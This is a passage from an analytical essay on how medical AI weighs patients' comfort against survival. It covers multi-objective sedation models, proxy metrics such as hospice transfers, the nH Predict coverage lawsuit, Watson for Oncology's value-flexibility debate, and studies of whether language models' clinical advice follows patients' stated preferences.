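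Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, criticised an earlier version of the European guidance for leaving unclear when suffering counts as untreatable and for not adequately distinguishing deep sedation from slow euthanasia. The revised guidance partly addresses this criticism by treating fluids as a separate decision and calling suffering refractory only when professionals judge it untreatable and the patient finds it intolerable. If the patient can't take part, a representative or someone close to them takes part instead. A pain score can't replace the judgment that suffering is intolerable, so a dosing program could not decide by itself that Ruth should be sedated.

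### Weights that can be changed

If no single weight suits both Ruth and Martin, developers could make the weight adjustable. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the program takes the weights and the patient's condition as inputs and learns what to recommend for any combination of them. Ideally this produces the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other.

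*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compared three such programs with three conventional ones, using the same public database as the sedation study. The two goals were lower mortality and a shorter stay. Length of stay, which the paper treats mainly as a cost to the hospital, is a poor measure of comfort. Ruth might be glad to go home early, but a stay can also be short because the patient was discharged too soon or died on the first night.

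Bansal and Sharma conclude that the adjustable approach is promising, and single out one program based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Their results only partly support this. With all the weight on mortality, the program's estimated value was 0.913, against 0.883 for the best conventional program, but the confidence interval around the higher figure was 0.62 wide. With 40% of the weight on mortality, it did much worse than the same conventional program (0.560 against 0.883). These estimates come from weighted importance sampling, which relies on past patients whose treatment happened to match what the program would have recommended. Under another estimation method, the adjustable program scored slightly higher at most middling weights, but a conventional one scored higher whenever mortality had 80% of the weight or more.

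A program could score well at every weight without its advice changing sensibly as the weight changes. To check this, researchers would have to report which treatments the program recommends at each weight, but Bansal and Sharma report only the scores. Extreme weights will probably stay difficult, because old records contain few patients whose doctors accepted a large added risk of death for the sake of comfort, apart from those who were already dying. Neither study trained a policy with an adjustable weight on pain.

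Even a program that worked perfectly would need someone to choose how much weight it gives comfort against survival. At present developers choose, sometimes without treating it as a moral choice. A fixed default has some merit because it can be published, tested and applied to everyone alike, and a patient in septic shock cannot be asked to set the weight. Bansal and Sharma want clinicians to be able to adjust the trade-off at the bedside. A doctor knows the case, but may set the weight by her own feelings about pain and death, and nobody reading the recommendation would notice. A hospital has a financial interest in short stays, so it should not decide how much they count against a patient's survival.

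Ruth should set the weight on comfort, for the same reason that the decision about chemotherapy is hers. She doesn't need to think in terms of *w*. Her doctor can describe the two options, with the pain and risk of each, and if she picks Y, her weight on death is below 8. If she would still pick it at a 45% risk of death, her weight is below about 2.7. A program could help by reporting the weight at which its recommendation switches, as well as the recommendation itself. If it recommended X at every weight from 1 to 50, the doctor could simply recommend X, but if it switched at 8, the doctor would know that the answer depends on what Ruth wants.

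Someone else has to decide how much weight Martin's comfort gets against his survival. A default that strongly favours survival is defensible in his first days, provided that people outside the development team, including former intensive care patients, have agreed to it and his doctors can see it. His sister may not know what he would say about dialysis, but she might know whether he refused painkillers after an operation or feared pain more than anything.

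## Measured outcomes and the patient's own goals

Even if Ruth sets the weight on her own comfort, someone has to check afterwards whether she got the care she asked for. Hospitals mostly check what is easier to count, such as deaths, readmissions and days in a bed. Each of these is a proxy outcome, something measurable that people use in place of what they really want. Proxies are unavoidable, since no hospital can record everything that mattered to a patient, and a good proxy rises and falls with the real thing. The worry is that in serious illness many of them don't. As an argument, it runs:

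1. Developers train programs, and hospitals judge them, on outcomes that appear in the records.
2. The records seldom contain patients' goals in a form that a program or an auditor can use.
3. A recorded outcome can improve while patients' goals go unmet, and sometimes because they go unmet.

If all this is right, a better score does not by itself show that patients are getting the care they want. The same would be true in a hospital with no computers, but it matters more for software because a program built to maximise a score will widen any gap between the score and patients' goals faster than a busy doctor who is aware of the score but not focused on it.

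### What the records contain

Developers do depend on the records, but they can predict outcomes other than deaths and readmissions. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 studies of models that predict how patients will rate their own pain, movement or quality of life after treatment. The best models' AUCs averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94. About two-thirds of the studies concerned bone, joint or spine surgery, after which nearly everyone is alive and able to fill in a questionnaire. Where researchers checked which inputs mattered most, patients' own ratings from before treatment ranked first or second.

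Records of patients' goals are often missing, late or vague. *Inadequate, Missing, or Inaccessible Goals of Care Documentation Is Ethical Concern* (Kusterbeck, 2025) summarises several recent studies. In one, the first documented conversation about goals came a median of 28 days before death, and the first about who should decide for the patient came eight days before. Another, of 5,475 patients at 21 hospitals, found that seriously ill people with dementia were more likely than others to have their prognosis recorded but less likely to have their values recorded. Among 429 notes about children's goals of care, only a third covered planning for the end of life, and staff had filed some notes under that heading by mistake.

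Advance directives are of limited help. Balch and colleagues point out that few patients have one, and that the usual form covers resuscitation, breathing tubes and hospital admission but not feeding tubes or months on a ventilator. The gaps in the form matter somewhat less now that language models can read free-text notes that earlier software could not use, but the models can't find a patient's wishes in the notes if nobody discussed them with the patient.

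The third premise is only that scores can diverge from patients' goals. How often they do depends on the proxy and the patient. For example, health spending was a poor proxy for medical need in a well-known American program that selected patients for extra help, because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. *The PALLI-AI Framework* recounts that when researchers corrected the measure, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The framework asks designers of palliative tools to state that survival, cost or use of services is not their only proxy for need. The case is also somewhat encouraging, since a better measure fixed much of the problem.

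### Thirty-day deaths and transfers to hospice

Hospitals had trouble with proxy measures long before they had AI. Regulators and the public often judge surgeons by how many patients die within 30 days of an operation, so a death on day 31 does not count against the surgeon. Suppose a man has been on a ventilator since his heart operation and has stopped improving by day 24, and his wife says he would never have wanted this. The surgeon then has a reason to ask her to continue treatment for another week.

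Some intensive care doctors say they have seen this happen, but it is hard to know how common it is. A 2014 analysis of national American records found that survival after heart surgery worsened just after day 30. A 2017 study compared Massachusetts, which reported deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery, with New York, which also counted later deaths in hospital, and found no such effect. Surgeons also have better reasons to continue treatment. Many late complications are treatable, and patients who agree to a dangerous operation usually expect some time in intensive care afterwards.

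Counting deaths in hospital creates the opposite incentive. *One Example of Healthcare Misinformation* (2023) explains that if a patient dies after a transfer to hospice, the death does not count towards the hospital's mortality, even if the patient never left the bed. If a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 50 die there, its mortality rate is 5%. Transferring 15 of those 50 to hospice in their last days lowers the rate to 3.5%, even if no patient lives longer.

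In June 2023 NBC News reported accusations that HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, encouraged such transfers. It interviewed 27 doctors and six nurses who worked, or had worked, at 16 HCA hospitals in seven states. According to KFF Health News' *Doctors Allege HCA Hospitals Push Hospice Care To Lift Mortality Stats*, all of them said their hospitals pushed palliative and end-of-life care to improve their figures. Click2Houston's *Doctors, families say HCA hospitals press them to move loved ones* (2023) notes that transfers to hospice had grown faster at HCA than nationally, while deaths in its hospitals were below average.

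Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics* describes an algorithm under which patients who scored high on an index became candidates for palliative care. It also reports that almost a third of palliative consultations at one hospital led to hospice. According to Healthcare Dive, a health workers' union argued that senior executives' bonuses depended partly on a mortality index that left out deaths after discharge.

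HCA denied all this. A spokesperson said it was "untrue and wrong" to suggest that anything other than a physician's independent judgment determined patients' care, according to *Physicians say HCA hospitals push patients to hospice care for metrics* in Becker's ASC Review. The company called the union's report propaganda and would not discuss the algorithm with NBC. NHPCO, the American hospice trade body, said in *Debunking Hospice Myths Propagated by Recent News Story* (2023) that it could not comment on HCA but had already raised concerns about hospitals pressing hospices to admit patients in the last hours of life.

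Thirty-three interviews are enough to take the accusation seriously but not to establish how widespread the practice was. The figures can't settle the question either, because palliative teams see many dying people, and it may be proper for a third of their consultations to end in hospice. A transfer to hospice would improve the hospital's mortality figure by the same amount whether the patient was Ruth or Martin. If Ruth were in hospital, the transfer might be exactly what she had asked for, but for Martin on his fourth day, it would end his chance of recovery.

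### An insurer's forecast of recovery

The best-documented dispute over a proxy in a medical algorithm concerns nH Predict, which forecasts how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Its main users are insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to standard Medicare. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the length of stay and gives a target date for going home.

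A forecast like this has good arguments in its favor. Nursing homes have sometimes kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare was paying, and most people would rather be at home. A family that knows roughly when to expect a frail parent can arrange a bed downstairs and a carer. But the length of past stays is a poor measure of how much care people needed. In their investigation of the program for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) quote the physician and bias researcher Ziad Obermeyer, who says that "length of stay is not some biological variable". It also depends on family help, stairs at home and whether the patient could afford to stay. The forecast can also make itself come true, as a forecast of death can, because many patients will leave when the insurer stops paying.

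Ross and Herman describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The program predicted that she would need a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or get to the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further treatment, but by then she had used up her savings.

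Ross and Herman also obtained internal targets showing that naviHealth expected its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The target covered all of a manager's patients together, so at 1%, ten people with 100 predicted days between them could stay for 101. A manager with one slow-healing patient would need others to leave early. Former employees said they could lose their jobs for missing the target. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to individual patients, and that doctors decided on coverage using Medicare's criteria. A spokesman also told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

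In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

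In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary. According to the company, coordinators may approve care, but only physicians deny coverage, and they do so without relying on the program. It also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023.

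The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. If the forecast helps set the review date and the coordinator's targets depend on it, it influences which cases reach the doctor and when, even if a doctor signs every denial. Members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, that its denial rate for nursing facilities had more than doubled in the two years after the purchase of naviHealth. They added that insurers' employees may have felt pressure to follow machine recommendations. The timing fits the accusation, but the purchase changed much more than the software, and those other changes may have contributed to the increase.

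The 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict is an allegation in the lawsuit. It is the share of denials reversed among patients who appealed, and by the same account those patients were about 0.2% of the total. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by federal inspectors at HHS OIG, gives firmer figures for requests in June 2024 to enter a nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of denials by 19 insurers, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed, or about 17% of all denials (0.18 × 0.95). The true share of mistaken denials could be anywhere from near 17% to almost all of them. Insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials by naviHealth, which handled half of all requests. This suggests that something was wrong with the initial decisions, but it does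 not test nH Predict if, as the company says, coordinators had stopped using the program for admissions a year earlier.

The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used the program to deny coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith because the insurer's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A magistrate judge then ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but did not make the company disclose the program's data or source code (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026)).

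On 1 September 2026 the court allowed the company to amend its answer (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The company had asked to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices filed with a regulator (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, meaning that the plaintiffs cannot yet sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, with the case ready for trial in about December 2027, but at the September hearing the court told both sides to propose later dates.

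Even an accurate forecast based on when similar patients went home would leave out what the patient wants to recover for. Suppose Ruth breaks her hip and wants two more weeks of therapy so that she can stand at her granddaughter's wedding. Delays in appeals are also worse for people like her. Chris Comfort, of a palliative and hospice facility in New York, told Ross and Herman that patients with three months to live face an appeals process that can last two and a half years.

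### Applying the same test to palliative care

Advocates of palliative care tend to be quick to see the problem with an insurer's targets and slower to see it in their own. The Pennsylvania prompts led to more documented conversations and probably less chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, and the Mayo program may have reduced readmissions. These are all proxies, and each can improve for reasons a patient would welcome or would object to:

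| Measure | A change the patient wanted | A change the patient did not want |
|---|---|---|
| More documented conversations | The doctor asks what matters to her and changes the plan | The doctor fills in a template that nobody reads again |
| Fewer readmissions | A nurse controls his breathlessness at home | He stays at home, frightened, because he thinks hospital is no longer an option |
| Less late chemotherapy | She stops a drug that was making her miserable | Her doctor talks her out of a last attempt that she understood and wanted |

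Some dying patients want late chemotherapy, so the ideal rate is not zero. Suppose 10 of 100 dying patients receive it, and seven of them would have declined if somebody had explained their prognosis, while three would have gone ahead. If a program prompts good conversations, those seven stop treatment and the rate falls from 10% to 3%. A cruder program that stops treatment for seven of the ten at random also brings the rate down to 3%, but on average it leaves two people on drugs they don't want and takes treatment away from two who want it. That is fewer mismatches than before (four instead of seven), so even the crude program does some good overall, but the rate doesn't show that two patients lost treatment they wanted.

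Goals-of-care conversations reduce costs, according to research that Kusterbeck cites. The saving is a welcome side effect if patients choose less treatment once they understand their situation, but it also gives hospitals and insurers a reason to count a conversation as a success only when it ends in less treatment. *The PALLI-AI Framework* asks developers to declare whether their tool pushes towards comfort or towards intervention, and to justify its thresholds in those terms. A hospital could similarly report how many conversations ended with a patient asking for more treatment, and how many of those patients got it.

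### The dispute over advance care planning

The Pennsylvania and Duke prompts are based on the idea that talking about wishes in advance leads to goal-concordant care, which is care that matches the patient's stated goals. Researchers have tested this idea for decades, with disappointing results. The most famous trial, SUPPORT, published in 1995, tested an approach similar to today's software. It covered 4,804 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. Doctors of patients in the intervention group received computed forecasts of survival, and a trained nurse talked with patients and families about their wishes and passed these on. The researchers found no improvement in doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes about resuscitation, in time spent in intensive care before death, or in pain.

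In 2021 three American palliative care physicians, Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold, argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that advance care planning, the process of discussing and recording wishes about future treatment, does not do what its supporters hoped. For it to work, patients must know what they would want in situations they have never been in. Somebody must record those wishes accurately, the document must be at hand months or years later, the surrogate and the doctors must follow it, and its instructions must fit the patient's actual situation. If there were eight such steps and each worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all eight would work for only 43% of patients (0.9⁸). The three physicians still wanted patients to name a surrogate, but they thought that effort and money should go into better conversations when a real decision has to be made.

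Defenders of planning replied that the critics had attacked an outdated version. Newer programs spend less time on hypothetical treatments and more on preparing patients and surrogates to make decisions when the time comes, which is close to what the critics recommend. Defenders also argued that planning has benefits other than goal-concordant care. A Boston trial published in 2019 tested the approach to serious illness conversations that the Pennsylvania clinicians later learned. It found no significant improvement in goal-concordant care or in how peaceful patients felt, but moderate or severe anxiety and depression were about half as common a few months later. But a European trial of 1,117 people with advanced lung or bowel cancer, published in 2020, found that structured planning conversations did not improve quality of life.

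Some trials have also found the effect that the critics say is missing. In a Melbourne hospital, researchers randomised 309 patients aged 80 or over to receive planning or not, and 56 died within six months. Staff knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had received planning (86%) and 8 of the 27 who had not (30%). The numbers are small. The outcome also required staff to know the wishes, so planning could improve the result just by getting them on record. Morrison, Meier and Arnold's objections are strongest against forms that healthy people fill in years ahead, whereas these patients were already old and in hospital, and the decisions were only months away.

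A conversation prompted by a machine can be worth having even if it is a poor measure of whether care matches the patient's goals. Ruth faces her decision next week, so most of the steps that can fail in long-range planning don't arise, and a prompt can help her even if the sceptics are right. But a hospital that counts every completed form as goal-concordant care would be assuming a link that the trials have mostly not shown.

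### Measuring whether care matched the patient's goals

The defenders' most technical reply was that the trials may have missed a real benefit because goal-concordant care is so hard to measure. This is plausible. Suppose a measure classifies each patient's care correctly 80% of the time, and the true share of patients with goal-concordant care is *p*. The share that researchers observe is then

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

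If planning raises the true share from 60% to 70%, the observed share rises only from 56% to 62%. A trial would need almost three times as many patients to detect this smaller difference. But this measurement error is not evidence that planning works, because a poor measure can also make it hard to tell that nothing has changed.

The most direct way to measure whether care matches a patient's goals is to ask the patient. An interviewer asks Ruth whether she would rather have care that extends life as much as possible, even with more discomfort, or care that relieves discomfort, even if it means a shorter life. The interviewer then asks which of the two she thinks she is getting. Care is concordant if the answers match. This method is quick, and the patient is the right person to ask. But many people want both, and Ruth could be wrong about what her treatment is for, as plenty of patients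 on palliative chemotherapy are. The sickest patients, who face the largest decisions, can't take part at all.

After a death, researchers can interview relatives, who often saw things that were never recorded. Their answers also reflect grief, guilt and how kind the staff were. A daughter who never discussed her father's wishes with him can only guess whether they were met, and some patients leave nobody to interview.

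Reviewers can instead compare the goals in a patient's chart with the treatment he received. This works well for a clear instruction, such as a refusal of resuscitation, but badly for a goal such as "wants to be comfortable but isn't ready to give up", which is compatible with almost any treatment. The comparison also leaves out patients whose goals nobody wrote down, so a hospital can look good because it recorded goals for only the easiest cases.

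Software can read far more charts than people can. Alaa Albashayreh, a nursing researcher whose work Kusterbeck describes, tested four language-processing models on clinical notes, and the best of them was noticeably better at finding conversations about goals than conversations about naming a surrogate. Albashayreh wants hospitals to track both whether and when these conversations happen, because one held eight days before death is probably too late to change much. Tracking both would be better than counting forms. But judging whether three months of treatment were consistent with a conversation is much harder than finding the conversation, and a program that tries to do so will lack any information missing from the notes.

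All these methods assume the patient has a stable goal to compare the care with, but people change their minds. Ruth may put comfort first in January and ask for the drugs in March, when the wedding is near. Balch and colleagues note that survivors judge their earlier wishes with hindsight, and that after a death nobody can confirm whether the patient got the care they wanted. Researchers therefore usually treat the last stated wish as the true one. This is reasonable if the patient stated it recently and was thinking clearly, but less so if she was delirious or said it two years before her cancer spread.

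A hospital can deal with part of this by dating each statement and comparing every major decision with the latest statement made before it. If Ruth started the drugs in March at her own request, an auditor who looked only at her January note would wrongly count the treatment as a failure. No one can find a statement from Martin, so his care would count as neither concordant nor discordant. A hospital could treat many patients like him badly without its score changing.

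## Whether machine advice responds to what the patient values

If a hospital compares a patient's care with her wishes only afterwards, it will find any mismatch too late to help her, so it is better for the advice to take her wishes into account from the start. Anyone can test whether a program does this before relying on it. The tester describes the same illness twice, once for a patient who wants comfort and once for a patient who wants as much time as possible, and checks whether the recommendation changes. If it stays the same, either the medical facts leave no real choice or the advice reflects somebody else's values.

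### The case for value-flexible programs

The philosophical debate began with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for ranking cancer treatments. Watson took the patient's age, type of cancer, test results and other illnesses from the medical record, and the doctor checked them. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, had trained the system, which could also draw on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It showed the doctor the ranked treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for to be considered, and red for not recommended. The doctor could also look up each treatment's side effects, such as vomiting, and the evidence for using it.

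McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that systems like this threaten patients' autonomy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ranking treatments requires a view about which outcomes are worth having, as well as medical facts.
2. Patients differ about this, so the best treatment for one may be wrong for another with the same disease.
3. Watson ranked every patient's options by one value, longer life, and gave no sign that this was a value at all.
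4. In shared decision-making, the patient's own values should drive the ranking.
5. Such systems therefore threaten autonomy unless they are value-flexible, meaning that their ranking changes when the patient's goals differ.

Most people would accept that rankings depend on values and that patients' values differ. The description of Watson is slightly imprecise, because the system ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without signs of the cancer, rather than by length of life. Disease-free survival means little for Ruth, who will never be free of the disease. But both measures leave out nausea, fear and time at home. A doctor who sees a treatment in green may also think the computer has found the right treatment, when it has only found the one that scores best on survival.

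The fourth step is the most open to dispute. A defender of Watson could say that the patient's values come in when she and her doctor discuss the list. McDougall replies that her values then enter only as a reaction to a ranking based on other values. How much that matters depends on how people respond to ranked lists. If Ruth sees a third course of drugs at the top in green and palliative care further down in amber, she has to argue against the computer's ranking to get what she asked for, and a less confident patient might give in. If her oncologist already knows what she wants and uses the list only for its survival figures, the order will do little harm.

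Value sensitive design is a method for building human values into a technology from the start, but designers had mostly applied it to values that a whole community shares. McDougall wanted each patient to be able to supply their own. She found a precedent in software for urban planning, whose designers expected bitter disputes and so let each group name the values that mattered to it and judge the alternatives by them. A medical version might improve on ordinary consultations, because doctors often fail to ask patients about their goals and the software could prompt them to do so. She left open how it would keep up with a patient's changing priorities, and what should happen when doctor and patient disagree.

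### Objections and a proposed test

One of Di Nucci's three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* is that the argument confuses AI with machine learning. In Di Nucci's usage, AI imitates human abilities, while machine learning does calculations beyond them. Di Nucci adds that calling Watson "AI" makes it sound more frightening than it is. This may be a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but the argument does not depend on the label, because a printed table that ranked treatments by survival would raise the same problem.

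Di Nucci also thinks personalised medicine can do more than the argument assumes. He argues that programs with enough data should cope with the differences between people better than overworked oncologists do, and that a general argument should not rest on one version of one company's product. He is right about what is possible, and McDougall would agree, since she wants developers to build such programs. But a program can tailor treatment to the genes in Ruth's tumour without taking account of the wedding in May.

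The most serious objection, from Di Nucci, is that doctors ask Watson for advice and then make the decision with the patient, who has a right to take part in deciding but not in compiling the evidence. Human doctors also present ranked options, and this isn't considered a threat from technology. The distinction between advice and decision is sound, but a ranked list contains value judgments as well as evidence. For example, the evidence may show that a drug adds about two months and makes most patients sick, but ranking the drug above going home implies that two months are worth the sickness.

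Di Nucci ends by worrying that including the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Suppose the program takes in Ruth's dislike of nausea along with her blood tests, and marks the third course of drugs red. Her oncologist can't tell whether the drugs would fail or would work but make her sicker than she is willing to be. To avoid this, the program can first show its forecast for each treatment, which doesn't depend on her wishes, and then show how their ranking changes with what she wants, for example through an adjustable weight on comfort.

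McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had never predicted a technological apocalypse. She saw both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making in systems like Watson.

Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela come much closer to her position in a later work, a chapter in *Ethics of medical AI*. They accept that IBM's choice of disease-free survival turned a contested goal into the default, and warn that companies may prefer a goal because it is easy to put into numbers. They also doubt that Watson worked well. Studies mostly measured how often it agreed with expert doctors, and agreement ranged from about 40% in South Korea to 96% for lung cancer in an Indian study with IBM funding. The Indian researchers counted a match if the experts' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber groups. Agreement cannot show that Watson was better than the experts,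 and it doesn't measure whether the treatment suited the patient. Hospitals in South Korea and Copenhagen decided not to adopt the system.

Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed measuring Watson's effect on patients by value-congruence, which is whether the treatment a patient chooses matches what she has said matters to her. The measure comes from research on decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. If patients made fewer congruent choices when their doctors used Watson, that would be evidence that the system was harming their autonomy. They add that harm could come from the way Watson presents its results or from the way it produces its knowledge. For instance, if the studies behind a program never measured quality of life, the program can't help Ruth find the treatment that offers the best quality of life,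 however well it presents its results.

Researchers would have to ask patients about their values before showing them any advice. Otherwise a program that persuaded Ruth to care most about extra months would get a perfect score, because her choice would match her new values. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) describes several ways software can steer people without their noticing, through defaults, the order of the options and what it emphasises, but does not estimate how common they are. Asking early has a drawback, since a good talk with a doctor can also change what a patient wants. Someone who learns that the drugs will probably fail may have excellent reasons to revise her goals.

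### Alice, Bob and machine paternalism

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that disclosing what a program maximises is not enough to tell a doctor when to trust it. Their example is an invented patient, Alice, who has just learned that she has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be there when her granddaughter is born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is her best option. His program recommends palliative care and cannot explain why, but studies show that its recommendations lead on average to better outcomes than doctors' unaided judgment.

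Bob does know that the program maximises quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. Since Alice wants to reach a date, he may be tempted to ignore the recommendation. But he doesn't know what the program expects chemotherapy to do to her. These invented figures show two possibilities:

| | Average survival | Quality of life (0 to 1) | Quality-adjusted months | Chance of living six months |
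|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy, if her cancer responds | 8 months | 0.4 | 3.2 | 65% |
| Chemotherapy, if it does not | 4 months | 0.4 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Palliative care | 5 months | 0.7 | 3.5 | 30% |

The program recommends palliative care to Bob whether or not the cancer would respond to chemotherapy, because palliative care gives the most quality-adjusted months in both cases. Palliative care gives Alice a 30% chance of meeting her granddaughter, while chemotherapy would give her a 65% chance if the cancer responds and 15% if it doesn't. The program might also predict that chemotherapy would cause her severe pain. Alice says she puts time before comfort, but she may have been imagining moderate discomfort, and she might change her mind if she knew about the predicted pain.

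A program that maximised length of life would not settle which treatment to recommend either. Suppose one treatment gives every patient seven months, while another gives 40% of them two years and the rest three months. The second has the higher average (11.4 months against 7), but it gives Alice only a 40% chance of living until the birth, while the first guarantees that she will.

Muralidharan and colleagues call this danger machine paternalism. Paternalism means making a choice for someone, supposedly for her own good, when the choice is hers to make. If Bob follows the program whenever its goal resembles Alice's and overrules it otherwise, he still can't give her a reason she could examine. On this view, even when the decision is right, the patient is entitled to understand how the treatment serves what she cares about. A doctor who says "trust me, I've known you for thirty years" may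 know exactly what his patient would want, and she may have good grounds to believe him, but he has still taken a decision that belonged to her.

They think value-flexibility would help but not suffice, because it is hard to turn a milestone such as a birth into a setting in a program. They would like a program whose value judgments are explicit, so that Alice and Bob can reason from them together. This model is still hypothetical.

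Bob can do more than obey the program or ignore it, so the argument is overstated. When a program with a good record disagrees with him, he has a reason to check Alice's kidneys again or ask a colleague whether he is being too hopeful. Doctors can't fully explain their own hunches either, and patients reasonably accept some of that. But the case does show that Bob would do better to ask the program for estimates instead of a recommendation. If it estimated Alice's chance of living six months with each treatment, and how ill each would make her, she could make the choice herself. Those estimates might also be hard to explain, but researchers can check them against what happens to patients, which nobody can do with a bare recommendation.

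Language models have made the milestone problem easier, because Alice can type a sentence about the birth and the reply will almost certainly mention it. The sentence is less certain to change the recommendation.

### Language models' priorities in clinical dilemmas

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to infer models' values from their choices in 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options and a statement of what the patient or surrogate wanted. A language model drafted the cases, and doctors rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

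The analysis uses four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). For each principle, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Committing a psychiatric patient to hospital against his will, for example, might score +1 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. If Δ is the difference between the two options' scores on a principle, and *p* is the share of answers that favour the first option, then

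log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + *w*₃Δ₃ + *w*₄Δ₄

The researchers find the weights *w* that best fit all 50 cases. A model that keeps choosing what the patient wants, at the expense of the other principles, gets a large weight on autonomy. The researchers then convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models were at least as close to the group's overall priorities as a typical physician was. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. That is worrying for someone like Ruth, whose case for refusing the drugs rests mainly on what she wants.

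The shares exaggerate the differences. With the formula Chandak and colleagues used, a value with seven times another's share has a weight only about 0.5 higher. A decision-maker with those weights would choose the favoured value about 62% of the time in a dilemma between only those two.

The scores for each option are also debatable. When eight physicians rescored the cases, pairs agreed only 59% of the time, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top value under the new scores. The ranking of models by how closely they matched the physicians changed less. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals, and even a perfect match with them would not show that a model shares patients' priorities. OpenAI paid for part of the research.

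The models were also far more consistent than the physicians. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, whereas in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. Their written answers usually discussed values on both sides before repeating the same recommendation. A patient who doubts one doctor's advice can ask another doctor, but asking the same chatbot again will probably produce the same advice. Asking a different chatbot may be more useful, since Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between how much priorities varied from model to model and from physician to physician.

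One of their checks comes close to the test of describing the same illness with different goals. For three models, the researchers rewrote the sentences about values in each case. Rewording them without changing the meaning altered fewer than 9% of recommendations, while reversing their ethical content altered 23%, so the models were responding to more than wording. Still, about three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same after the reversal. That can be appropriate, since one patient's wishes shouldn't decide who gets a scarce organ, for instance. But an unchanged recommendation would be wrong in Ruth's case, where both options are medically reasonable and she bears nearly all the consequences.

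### What happens when a patient states a preference

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) used two case descriptions drawn from the records of patients on Medicaid and varied only what the patient said. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a drug or alcohol problem. Each description ended with one of 12 statements or with a note that the patient had expressed no preference. The statements formed six opposing pairs, such as favoring quality of life or length of life, and accepting or avoiding risks. Four models recommended treatment and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

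| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
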